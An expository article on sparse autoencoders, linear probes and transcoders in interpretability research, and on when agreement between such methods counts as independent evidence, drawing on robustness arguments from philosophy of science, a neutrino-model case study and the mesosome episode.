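# Agreement between sparse autoencoders, linear probes and transcoders as independent confirmation

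## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and transcoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, linear probes and transcoders to work out what information a neural network, usually a large language model, holds in its internal states. These tools belong to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples, such as texts that do or do not mention a certain bridge. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It breaks the network's internal states down into many recurring parts, which people then inspect and try to name. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but imitates one of the network's processing steps.

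Researchers often apply more than one of these tools to the same network. For example, an SAE may have a feature that seems to represent the bridge, and a probe for the bridge may also work. The second result independently supports the claim that the network represents the bridge to the extent that the second method could have exposed an error the first would miss. That depends on what the tools have in common, so judging it requires knowing what each tool computes.

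### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, a design that passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, the activation, which often has a few thousand entries. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, split the work of a layer into two additions. Write h for the activation that enters the layer:

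m = h + Attention(h, activations of earlier tokens)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), or feed-forward block, works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the activation; each adds its output to what is already there. After any layer, then, a token's activation is the sum of its starting vector and everything the blocks so far have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. (Both formulas leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, in front of each block.)

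Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out the classic form of the MLP:

MLP(m) = W₂ σ(W₁m + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns m into a much longer vector. The function σ then acts on each entry separately. In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. W₂ shortens the result to the length of the residual stream. The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons.

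Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several things that appear unrelated. This makes them hard to interpret, even though neurons seem like the natural place to search for meaning because the nonlinearity treats each one separately. A neuron would be easy to interpret if, for example, it were active only on the word "blue" and changing its value moved the network's output towards or away from blue things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that recordings from biological brains also show polysemanticity.

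### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. A concept is a property that people name and illustrate with labelled examples, and it may not match any feature.

In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Even a plane (d = 2) can hold three features, A, B and C, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Each unit vector then has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. If only A is present, at strength 1, a measurement along A gives 1, and measurements along B and C give −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so A is recovered without interference. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the measurement along A drops to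 0.5, and if all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel and every measurement is zero. The packing therefore works for features that seldom occur together, which is why superposition is associated with sparsity. The example also produces polysemantic neurons, since each coordinate axis responds to at least two of the three features, however the axes are drawn.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues warn that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The hypothesis has still shaped the tools by giving researchers a reason to look for directions in activation space instead of single neurons, and for more directions than there are dimensions.

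### Linear probes

Training a linear probe starts with a concept and a set of labelled texts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that detect concepts in a model or steer its output with them, uses the Golden Gate Bridge as an example. Researchers have a language model respond to ordinary instructions and mention the bridge in its responses, which serve as the positive examples. The negative examples are responses to other instructions, written without that requirement. The main experiments use 144 training examples per concept, half of them positive. The researchers then run all the texts through the network under study and record its activations at a chosen layer.

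The usual probe is logistic regression. It has a weight vector w and a bias b, and it converts an activation h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Training looks for the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The loss is small when the probe gives high probabilities to positives and low ones to negatives. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, which has no bias term, every token inherits the label of its text, so that the word "the" in a passage about the bridge counts as a positive example. Labels of this kind are cheap but rough.

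Difference in means needs no optimisation at all. It takes the average activation over the positive examples and subtracts the average over the negative ones:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The score of a new activation h is w · h. Turning the score into a yes or no requires a cutoff. Wu and colleagues choose the cutoff that maximises F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

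Difference in means and logistic regression can produce different directions from the same data. Suppose activations vary widely along some direction for reasons unrelated to bridges, and the bridge texts average slightly higher along it. Difference in means includes that direction in w, in proportion to the gap between the averages. Logistic regression can give little weight to a direction that predicts the label so poorly, but it can also overfit a small training set more easily.

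### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE starts from activations alone. It is a small network with one wide hidden layer, and its task is to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. One entry is a latent. Many papers say "feature" instead, but Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several other meanings, and the distinction matters when the question is whether the latents match anything the network represents. Each latent i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The encoder computes how active the latent is, and the decoder adds up the contributions:

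zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here c is a constant vector and ĥ is the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, train with the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over a large body of text. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which charges for every unit of latent activity, and the number λ sets the price. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vector closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could halve zᵢ, double dᵢ and lower the penalty while changing nothing in the reconstruction. Other versions fix every decoder vector at length 1 for the same purpose.

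Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

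Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute. Because it penalizes the size of zᵢ, it also causes shrinkage, meaning it lowers a latent's activation even when the latent clearly should be active. Two popular alternatives avoid this.

- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold θᵢ. Write aᵢ = eᵢ · h + bᵢ. If aᵢ exceeds θᵢ the latent keeps the full value aᵢ, and otherwise it is zero. The penalty now falls on the count of active latents, and training works around the missing slope with an approximate gradient.
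- TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest values of aᵢ for each activation and sets all others to zero. Barez and colleagues report that k commonly lies between 32 and 150.

In the 34-million-latent SAE, Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, although no part of this procedure specifies bridges. A later edition of the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), adds a test in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This latent had the highest average activity of any in the dictionary on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in those languages.

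The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires more weakly on nearby attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on a web forum, objects that most of the latent's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. With a high threshold the latent is still a good detector of the bridge, but with a threshold of zero it detects something much broader. A claim that "the SAE found the bridge" is therefore incomplete without a threshold.

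### Transcoders

A transcoder keeps the architecture of an SAE and changes the target. Dunefsky and colleagues feed it the input of an MLP and train it to predict that MLP's output:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · m + bᵢ)

loss = ‖MLP(m) − (c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A transcoder's encoder vectors are in the space of the MLP's inputs and its decoder vectors are in the space of the MLP's outputs, whereas in an SAE both are in the same space. Transcoders were designed to trace computations. When SAE latents are on either side of an MLP, the path from one to the other runs through many neurons, and the strength of their connection varies with the input. Between transcoder latents in different layers, the direct influence on the same token is the earlier latent's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the trained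 weights, so it is the same for every text.

The change of target also affects which properties get a latent. An SAE trained on m can lower its reconstruction error by representing any property that makes up a sizeable part of m. A transcoder does not lower its prediction error by representing a property that has no effect on the MLP's output, however prominent that property is in m. If two properties have the same effect on the MLP's output, the transcoder can represent both with one latent.

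Suppose that an MLP adds information about San Francisco to the residual stream when it receives an activation for "Golden Gate Bridge". A transcoder trained on that MLP would predict its output better with a latent whose encoder vector detects the bridge in m and whose decoder vector adds the San Francisco information. If the MLP did nothing specific with the bridge, the transcoder could lack a latent for it even though an SAE trained on the same activations had one.

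Two transcoder variants appear in later comparisons. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear map from the MLP's input to its output, so the latents only need to account for what a linear map cannot. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders.

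### A latent with a threshold is a linear classifier

For all their differences, the methods put the same kind of question to an activation. A latent with encoder vector e, bias b and fixed threshold θ fires when

e · h + b > θ

A logistic probe puts the probability of its concept above one half when

w · h + b > 0

A difference-in-means probe with cutoff t responds when w · h > t. In each case, the activations exactly at the limit form a flat boundary through activation space, and the detector responds to everything on one side of it, which is called a half-space. The condition for a transcoder latent is the same, with m in place of h. A single latent is therefore a linear classifier on activations, and Wu and colleagues use it as one when they score SAEs alongside probes.

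*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition under which a half-space can isolate a concept. One ReLU latent can perfectly separate the activations of texts that mention the bridge from those of all other texts if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets, meaning the smallest convex shapes that contain them, have no point in common. (For infinite sets, the theorem adds a condition about boundary points.) The hulls cannot overlap because a flat boundary that separates the two sets of points also separates their hulls. If a concept corresponds to middling values along some direction, with other texts both above and below, the hull of the other texts covers the middle too, so no single half-space can isolate the concept.

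The argument depends only on the boundary being flat, so it applies equally to probes, transcoder latents and SAE latents. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make the same point about SAE design: ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs have half-space receptive fields, which amounts to assuming that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others.

The methods differ in how they choose half-spaces. Training a probe means searching all directions for the one that best fits the labels. An SAE's half-spaces are optimised jointly to reconstruct activations from a few parts, while a transcoder's are optimised to predict the MLP's output. A probe's labels specify the concept before training, whereas with an SAE or a transcoder, a person searches the trained dictionary for a latent that fits the concept.

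That search can reintroduce the labels. In one of their set-ups, Wu and colleagues ran the labelled training texts through the SAE and scored every latent by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). They kept the latent with the highest score. Reconstruction had determined which half-spaces were available, but the researchers chose among them using the same labels used to train the probes.

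Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the whole dictionary, not only on its own encoder vector and a threshold, because a latent with a high aᵢ stays inactive if k others have higher values. Zhang and colleagues show that its firing region is only part of a half-space and can consist of several separate pieces. Hindupur and colleagues describe the region as a union of hyperpyramids, wedges that open out from a point, and conclude that TopK assumes concepts differ in angle. A variant, BatchTopK, spreads the budget of active latents over a batch of activations during training but uses one fixed threshold afterwards, according to Barez and colleagues. After training, each of its latents therefore fires on a half-space.

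Half-spaces can be compared directly only if they lie in the same space. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 10 and a transcoder on the MLP of layer 15 have different inputs, so their latents can be matched only by the texts that activate them. Dunefsky and colleagues faced this problem when comparing the interpretability of SAE and transcoder latents, so they trained the SAE on MLP inputs.

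### Shared ingredients

The more two methods share, the weaker the evidence from their agreement, because a fault in something they share can mislead both. What they share depends partly on the methods themselves and partly on how researchers set them up.

| Pair | Activations | Linearity | Sparsity | Training text | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and linear probe | Shared if both use the same layer and position in the network | Shared | SAE only, unless the probe is also limited to a few inputs | Usually different: broad text for the SAE, a small labelled set for the probe | Shared if the probe's labels also pick the latent |
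| SAE and transcoder | Shared input if the SAE uses MLP inputs; the targets still differ | Shared | Shared | Often the same | None in training; shared if one labelled set picks both latents |
| Linear probe and transcoder | Shared if the probe uses the MLP's input | Shared | Transcoder only, unless the probe is also limited to a few inputs | Usually different: a small labelled set for the probe, broad text for the transcoder | Shared if the probe's labels also pick the latent |

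## When agreement between methods is evidence

PolarBERT is a small transformer that physicists trained on records from IceCube, a neutrino telescope deep in the Antarctic ice. Each record lists the light pulses that the telescope's sensors picked up during one event, and the network uses them to estimate which direction the neutrino came from. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 256-entry activation that sums up each event in the network's last layer. One latent fires on bright events with clean pulses, and another on dim events that consist mostly of auxiliary pulses, which the detector does not fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise.

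The researchers then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which also works without labels. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The tenth direction separates the same kinds of events. It detected clean test events with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the SAE's bright-clean latent. For events full of auxiliary pulses, PCA scored 0.85 and the SAE's auxiliary latent 0.84. Because two methods that use no labels found the same structure, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues suggest that it is present in the representation and not peculiar to the SAE.

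A linear probe predicted the error in the network's direction estimate with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for that property. The researchers do not conclude that the probe was wrong, because they accept that an SAE may fail to isolate some of what the activation contains. A probe can also combine all 256 entries of the activation and learn from labels.

So a match between methods counted as evidence for a structure, but a mismatch did not count as evidence against it. Both readings may be right, but they depend on an argument researchers seldom write out.

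### The argument from agreement

1. Two methods both find a certain feature in a network.
2. If the feature is real, both methods would probably find it.
3. If it is not real, both methods would be unlikely to find it.
4. So the feature is probably real.

Philosophers of science call this a robustness argument. Their favourite example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach counts thirteen distinct methods Perrin could draw on for measuring Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. If matter were not made of atoms, agreement between all these methods would be a remarkable coincidence.

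The third premise is the hardest to establish because it requires the methods to make different errors, and two methods can each be fairly accurate without doing so. Suppose that each method falsely detects one in five of the features that are absent. They will rarely agree on a mistake if their errors fall on different features. But if they err on the same features, they will agree on one in five of the absent ones, and their agreement will be no more reliable than either result alone.

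People usually express this by asking for "independent" methods. The word can mean that the methods work by different processes, that their errors are uncorrelated, or that one method can rule out a rival explanation that the other leaves open. Two methods can be independent in one of these senses but not in another.

### Different processes

In 1983 the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that biologists trust what they see through a microscope partly because different kinds of microscope show the same structures although they work by "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" (quoted in Stegenga and Menon, 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). The philosopher Sylvia Culp similarly requires that the techniques not all rely on the same theoretical assumptions when researchers interpret the raw data. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the methods differ in their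 materials, assumptions or theories.

An SAE and PCA are partly independent in this sense. Unlike an SAE, PCA doesn't optimize for sparsity and requires its directions to be perpendicular. But both are fit to the same activations and describe them in terms of directions.

Two methods can safely share an assumption if it is certain enough. Two microscopes may both depend on wave optics, but Stegenga and Menon do not think this weakens their agreement, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share an assumption that could well be false. In interpretability, two methods can both rely on the rules of matrix multiplication without this problem, but the idea that concepts correspond to directions is still open to question.

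Using different processes also doesn't guarantee that agreement helps. Stegenga and Menon give the example of a murder in which half the suspects come from the town of La Jolla. A hair at the scene shows that the murderer is blond, and a blood test shows type A. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the rest, so the two clues together lower the probability to 0.33. This happens because of how the traits combine among the suspects, even though the hair analysis and the blood test share no important assumption.

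Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived, and they do not say that such cases are common in science. One could object that the clues were never independent with respect to this question. They reply that this objection changes the meaning of independence from a fact about two techniques to something one must judge separately for each hypothesis. That change seems worth making for interpretability, because an SAE and a probe may have little in common when the question is whether a latent was an accident of training, but a great deal in common when the question is whether a dataset contains a confound.

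### Uncorrelated errors

William Wimsatt, who wrote much of the early philosophical work on robustness, wanted the methods' chances of failure to be independent. As Schupbach restates the calculation, if each of n methods independently misleads researchers with probability p, the probability that all of them do so is pⁿ. With p = 0.2, that is 0.04 for two methods and 0.008 for three.

A fuller version, which Stegenga and Menon credit to Elliott Sober, compares how likely the results are if the hypothesis is true with how likely they are if it is false. The two results have to be independent in both situations:

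P(A and B find it | real) = P(A finds it | real) × P(B finds it | real)

P(A and B find it | not real) = P(A finds it | not real) × P(B finds it | not real)

The results of two good methods will be correlated overall, because both depend on whether the feature is present. The equations rule out any further correlation once the feature's presence or absence is held fixed. When they hold, the likelihood ratios of the two results multiply, so two results that each support the hypothesis support it more strongly together than either does alone.

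Suppose a researcher starts by giving a feature a probability of 0.5. Each method finds 80% of real features (its hit rate) and gives a positive result for 20% of features that are not real (its false-alarm rate). A positive result is then four times as likely if the feature is real, and a single one raises the probability to 0.80. Two with independent errors are sixteen times as likely:

P(real | both positive) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.94

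If half of the false alarms come from a common cause, such as a confound in a dataset that both methods use, two positive results raise the probability that the feature is real to only 0.85. When the feature is not real, this cause produces a false alarm in both methods with probability 0.1. When the cause is absent, each method gives a false alarm independently with probability 1/9, which keeps its overall rate at 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. Both methods therefore give a false alarm with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.11, nearly three times the figure for independent errors.

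| Relation between the methods | Both positive, if real | Both positive, if not real | P(real) after two positives | P(real) after one positive and one negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Half the false alarms from a common cause | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| All false alarms shared, hits independent | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| All false alarms and all hits shared | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Cannot happen |

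If the methods share all their false alarms but their hits remain independent, two positive results give a 0.76 probability that the feature is real, which is lower than the probability after one positive. If the first positive was a false alarm, the second method is certain to repeat it, but if the feature is real, the second method has a 20% chance of missing it. A second positive is therefore slightly more likely if the feature is not real, so it lowers the probability. A negative result from the second method would have shown that the feature is real, because a false alarm would have appeared in both methods.

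The case is extreme, but something close to it could occur. Flawed labels might mislead a probe and also lead a researcher to the wrong SAE latent, while the two methods still missed real features for different reasons. With these hit and false-alarm rates, the second positive stops raising the probability once the common cause accounts for about four fifths of the false alarms. If the methods share their hits as well, the second result duplicates the first, and the probability stays at 0.80.

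Adding more methods does not solve the problem if they all have the same weakness. If a common cause has a 0.1 probability of making every method report a feature that isn't there, the chance of a unanimous false alarm cannot fall below 0.1. Even if no method ever missed a real feature, their agreement could raise the probability that a feature is real from 0.5 to no more than about 0.91.

The starting probability matters too. A feature with a starting probability of 0.01 would reach only 0.14 after two independent positives. The false-alarm rate depends on how researchers use a method as well as on the method itself. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues point out that some of 1,024 latents may appear strongly associated with a concept by chance. Someone who searches the whole dictionary for a match will get more false alarms than someone who tests one latent chosen in advance.

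### Methods of unknown reliability

Researchers rarely know these rates. They may not even know whether a method works for the question at hand, in which case each new result is evidence about the method as well as the feature. Bovens and Hartmann model instruments with this kind of uncertain reliability in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. Their work led to the surprising conclusion that two positive results from one instrument can be stronger evidence than two from separate instruments. Claveau (2013) explains and then disputes this conclusion in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*.

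For example, suppose an instrument has a 10% chance of being reliable. A reliable instrument is always right, and an unreliable one answers at random, giving a positive result 20% of the time. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, one positive result raises it to 0.61. Positive results from two such instruments raise it to 0.71, but two from the same instrument raise it to 0.79. This is because an unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only 4% of the time, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is reliable and its results are correct.

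Claveau objects that unreliable methods in science seldom give random results. Someone who calculates a correlation from confounded data and runs the same command again will get the same misleading number. Claveau therefore replaces the random instrument with one that has a fixed bias towards positive or negative answers. Repeating the measurement then adds nothing, so the probability in the example stays at 0.61, and two fully independent instruments are always better than one used twice.

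Some SAE errors depend on the random seed, while others come from the training text or the SAE's design. Retraining with a new seed changes the seed-dependent errors, so a latent that keeps reappearing is good evidence that it isn't an accident of one run. The other errors can recur in every run, so agreement across seeds does little to rule them out.

Claveau also considers methods that share only part of their unreliability. With these methods, a second positive result can lower the probability, as in the 0.76 case, but only if the researcher started with very little trust in either method. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier show that more varied evidence can be weaker even when the methods are probably reliable.

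Claveau and Grenier's model separates a hypothesis from its testable consequences. Two methods can check the same consequence or different ones, and checking the same one can give stronger support. Suppose that a certain kind of consequence never occurs unless the hypothesis is true, and occurs only half the time when it is. A single confirmed consequence then proves the hypothesis, so checking one consequence twice can be more useful than checking two once each. If each method has an 80% chance of being reliable and an unreliable one is equally likely to favor a positive or a negative result, two positive results about the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.98, while positive results about two different consequences raise it to 0.96. The difference is small, but it contradicts the usual advice to vary the evidence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that this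 advice is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, compare several such models and find that the rule fails for different reasons in each, depending on what "unreliable" means. In practice, nobody can say how strongly agreement between methods supports a result without some idea of how those methods go wrong.

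### Excluding a rival explanation

Schupbach doubts that uncorrelated errors are what scientists look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. The experiments had nearly everything in common, so if some feature of the set-up had produced the motion in one, it would probably have done so in the others. Their errors were therefore strongly correlated. The mineral experiments were still worth doing, because they ruled out the idea that the motion came from a vital force in living matter.

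On this account, a new method adds evidence if it can distinguish the hypothesis from a rival that earlier results did not rule out. We should expect the new method to give the same result as the earlier one if the hypothesis is true, and a different result if the rival is true. The two methods need to differ only in whatever would produce that different result.

Stegenga and Menon partly agree. They accept that several rival hypotheses could explain the same set of results and so make those results correlated even when the hypothesis is false. They still defend uncorrelated errors as one good account of independent evidence, because two supporting results that meet this condition are sure to be stronger together than either is alone. But they concede that experimenters often won't be able to tell whether the condition holds. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's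 account when the agreement is between theoretical models.

The two approaches overlap, because the common cause in the numerical example is also a rival explanation of the match. If a further test showed that the common cause was absent, the probability after two positives would rise from 0.85 to 0.98, even though neither original method had changed. Schupbach's version is easier to use, because a researcher can list plausible rival explanations without knowing any error rates.

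In the neutrino study, the match with PCA is strong evidence against the explanation that the SAE's pressure towards sparsity created the distinction between clean and noisy events. PCA has no such pressure, so it would have little reason to find a similar direction if that explanation were true. The match is only slight evidence against another possibility, that the bright-clean latent was an accident of one training run. The better evidence against this is that the researchers trained four SAEs with different seeds and found a counterpart in each. In three of the four, it passed every control.

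The match does much less to rule out a confound in the events themselves. Events dominated by auxiliary pulses also tend to be dimmer in this sample, so both methods could combine noise and brightness in one direction whatever the network does with them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested for this by comparing clean and noisy events that were similar in brightness, number of pulses and other properties. The AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.79 for the bright-clean latent and from 0.85 to 0.73 for the PCA direction, so the correlated properties explain some of the original performance, but not all of it. The researchers also added artificial auxiliary pulses to events and ran them through the network again. The auxiliary latent became more active and the bright-clean latent less active, which is hard to explain if the latents respond only to something that happens to accompany auxiliary pulses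 in the sample.

None of this establishes that the network uses the structure. When the researchers set the bright-clean latent to zero, the average error in the predicted direction grew by 0.034 degrees. Removing unrelated latents that fire about as often increased it by 0.024 degrees. Replacing the whole activation with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees. The part of the network that computes the direction evidently barely uses this latent. However, a second output module, which the researchers trained to predict the size of the error from the same activations, did depend on it. "The feature is real" can therefore mean that the information is in the activation or that a particular computation relies on it, and the match with PCA supports only the first claim.

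### The mesosome

In a well-known case from biology, several methods supported the existence of a cell structure that probably never existed. In the 1950s and 1960s, electron micrographs of bacteria showed a bag-like membrane inside the cell. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James named it the mesosome and proposed that it was an organelle of many bacteria. As Stegenga and Menon recount, Fitz-James preserved the cells in several ways, saw mesosomes with both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to have seen them in living bacteria using a special stain. Others purified mesosomes, ran biochemical tests on them and found them in more species. Research on their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now regard the mesosome as an artifact of sample preparation.

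By Hacking's standard the evidence looked good, since light microscopes and electron microscopes work in very different ways. But the samples for both had been prepared with the same technique, which Stegenga and Menon call an inferential bottleneck. If the preparation made the structure, a better microscope would only show the artifact more clearly. They argue that the evidence was never sufficiently independent, but nobody could be sure of this before learning that the preparation was the problem.

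Philosophers disagree about what the episode shows. Culp sees it as a late success for robustness. In Schupbach's summary of this reading, biologists recognised the artifact when they found that whether mesosomes appeared depended on the preparation. The result was therefore not robust, and biologists rejected the mesosome by the same kind of reasoning that had supported it.

Nicolas Rasmussen, whose 1993 history of the case started much of the discussion, is less impressed. Fitz-James's results did not all agree. According to Rasmussen, supporters of the mesosome treated agreement as evidence for it and explained disagreement away as the result of differences in experimental set-up. If so, the argument from agreement offered little protection against error, because supporters could choose which results had to agree.

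Robert Hudson questions whether agreement settled the matter at all. He argues that the scientists were swayed more by one kind of evidence that they judged more reliable than the rest. This way of reasoning has a good statistical basis. A positive result from a method with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. Positive results from two independent methods with the same hit rate but false-alarm rates of 0.2 raise it to only 0.94. Finding out how often one method is wrong may therefore be a better use of time than adding another of unknown quality.

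These readings are partly compatible, since the new preparation methods could be both more reliable and different in the respect that mattered. Rasmussen's objection is the hardest to answer, because it concerns how researchers use the argument and would apply even to methods with uncorrelated errors.

A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it shares a bottleneck. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues offered six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacterium into another. All six depended on the same purification procedure. Critics replied that the samples might contain up to 5% protein, too little for the chemical tests of the time to detect, and that this protein could be the real cause. The objection to the evidence was fair, but Avery's group was right that the substance was DNA.

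### When methods disagree

With independent errors and the rates in the example, a positive result from one method and a negative result from the other cancel out, and the probability returns to 0.50. But this assumes that both methods tested the same claim, and in the neutrino study the probes and the latents often did not. For example, a probe on the whole activation explained 52% of the variance in how line-like an event's pattern of pulses is, and a probe on all the SAE's latents explained 53%. The best single latent explained only 12%, and it took 128 latents to reach 90% of the full SAE's score, so the information was in the SAE but spread across many latents. A successful probe and an unsuccessful search for a latent are consistent here, because the probe tests whether a concept can be read from the activation, while the search tests whether the SAE isolates it in a single latent.

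*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a real conflict between two analyses of the same network on the same algorithmic task. Each analysis produced an explanation that appeared valid, but the mechanisms they proposed cannot both be correct. Someone who read only one would have had no reason to suspect a problem, which is a reason to use more than one method even when the results conflict.

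A third possibility is that neither method is mistaken, because the network has no single correct set of parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest this about SAEs that divide the same activations into finer or coarser latents depending on the experimenter's choices. Biologists describe organisms at the level of organs, cells or molecules without asking which is the true one, and different descriptions of a network might likewise suit different purposes. If so, some disagreements are less worrying, but agreement also establishes less, because two methods may find the same useful description without showing that it is the only one.

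Disagreement poses a general problem for robustness arguments, since a researcher with mixed results cannot appeal to agreement. A defence of triangulation (using several kinds of evidence for one claim) listed on the philosophy archive PhilArchive answers that triangulation is valuable because it controls for the likely errors of particular procedures. On this view, a mismatch is a reason to look for the error or limitation behind it. In the neutrino study, for example, no latent in the last layer qualified as a detector of how deep in the ice an event occurred, and the best candidate had an AUROC of only 0.60. The researchers repeated the search in layer 2 and found a latent that scored 0.99. The network therefore did have the information, at least in layer 2, and the failure in the last layer showed only that the SAE there had no latent for it.

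A researcher might explain away any negative result from a second method by saying that the concept must be distributed, that it must be in another layer, or that the SAE was too small. That researcher would keep believing in the feature whatever the second method found, so a positive result does not count as a further test. Rasmussen saw the same danger in the mesosome case. These explanations for negative results are often correct, as the examples show, but they need tests of their own.

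Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their criteria before the final evaluation and reporting the replications that failed. The latent for auxiliary pulses detected noisy events about as well as the PCA direction did, but it passed all the controls in only one of the four SAEs, and one of the other three had no suitable latent. However, every SAE contained more than 100 latents that became more active as the share of auxiliary pulses rose and more than 100 that became less active. The match with PCA is therefore better evidence for a broad axis from clean to noisy events than for an individual latent at the noisy end.

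## What it takes for two methods to find the same feature

In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues matched SAE latents with a PCA direction by checking whether they separated the same kinds of events. Researchers also compare the vectors, or how a network's output changes when they remove each candidate feature. Two methods can match on one of these measures but not another. Factors unrelated to the feature can also raise or lower any of these measures.

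### Directions, firing and effects

Two methods find similar directions if their vectors have a high cosine:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers can compute it from the trained vectors without running any text through the network, but only if both vectors are in the same space. The cosine does not account for biases and thresholds, which can determine whether a detector is narrow or broad, as with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. It also does not show whether a latent ever fires or how later layers use its direction.

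Researchers compare firing by running the same texts through both detectors. They can correlate the scores if both are graded, or use AUROC if one is a yes-or-no label. This works for all three tools and across layers, but the result depends on the texts. In a collection of travel articles, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and a latent for San Francisco might fire on nearly the same passages. Simple agreement rates are also misleading for rare features. Two latents that each fire on 1% of tokens agree on 98% of tokens even if they never fire together. Similar firing also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

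Measuring effects requires an intervention. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, subtract a latent's contribution from the activation and record how the output changes. If eⱼ is the change from removing latent j and eₖ the change from removing latent k, their similarity is

mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √(mean ‖eⱼ‖² × mean ‖eₖ‖²)

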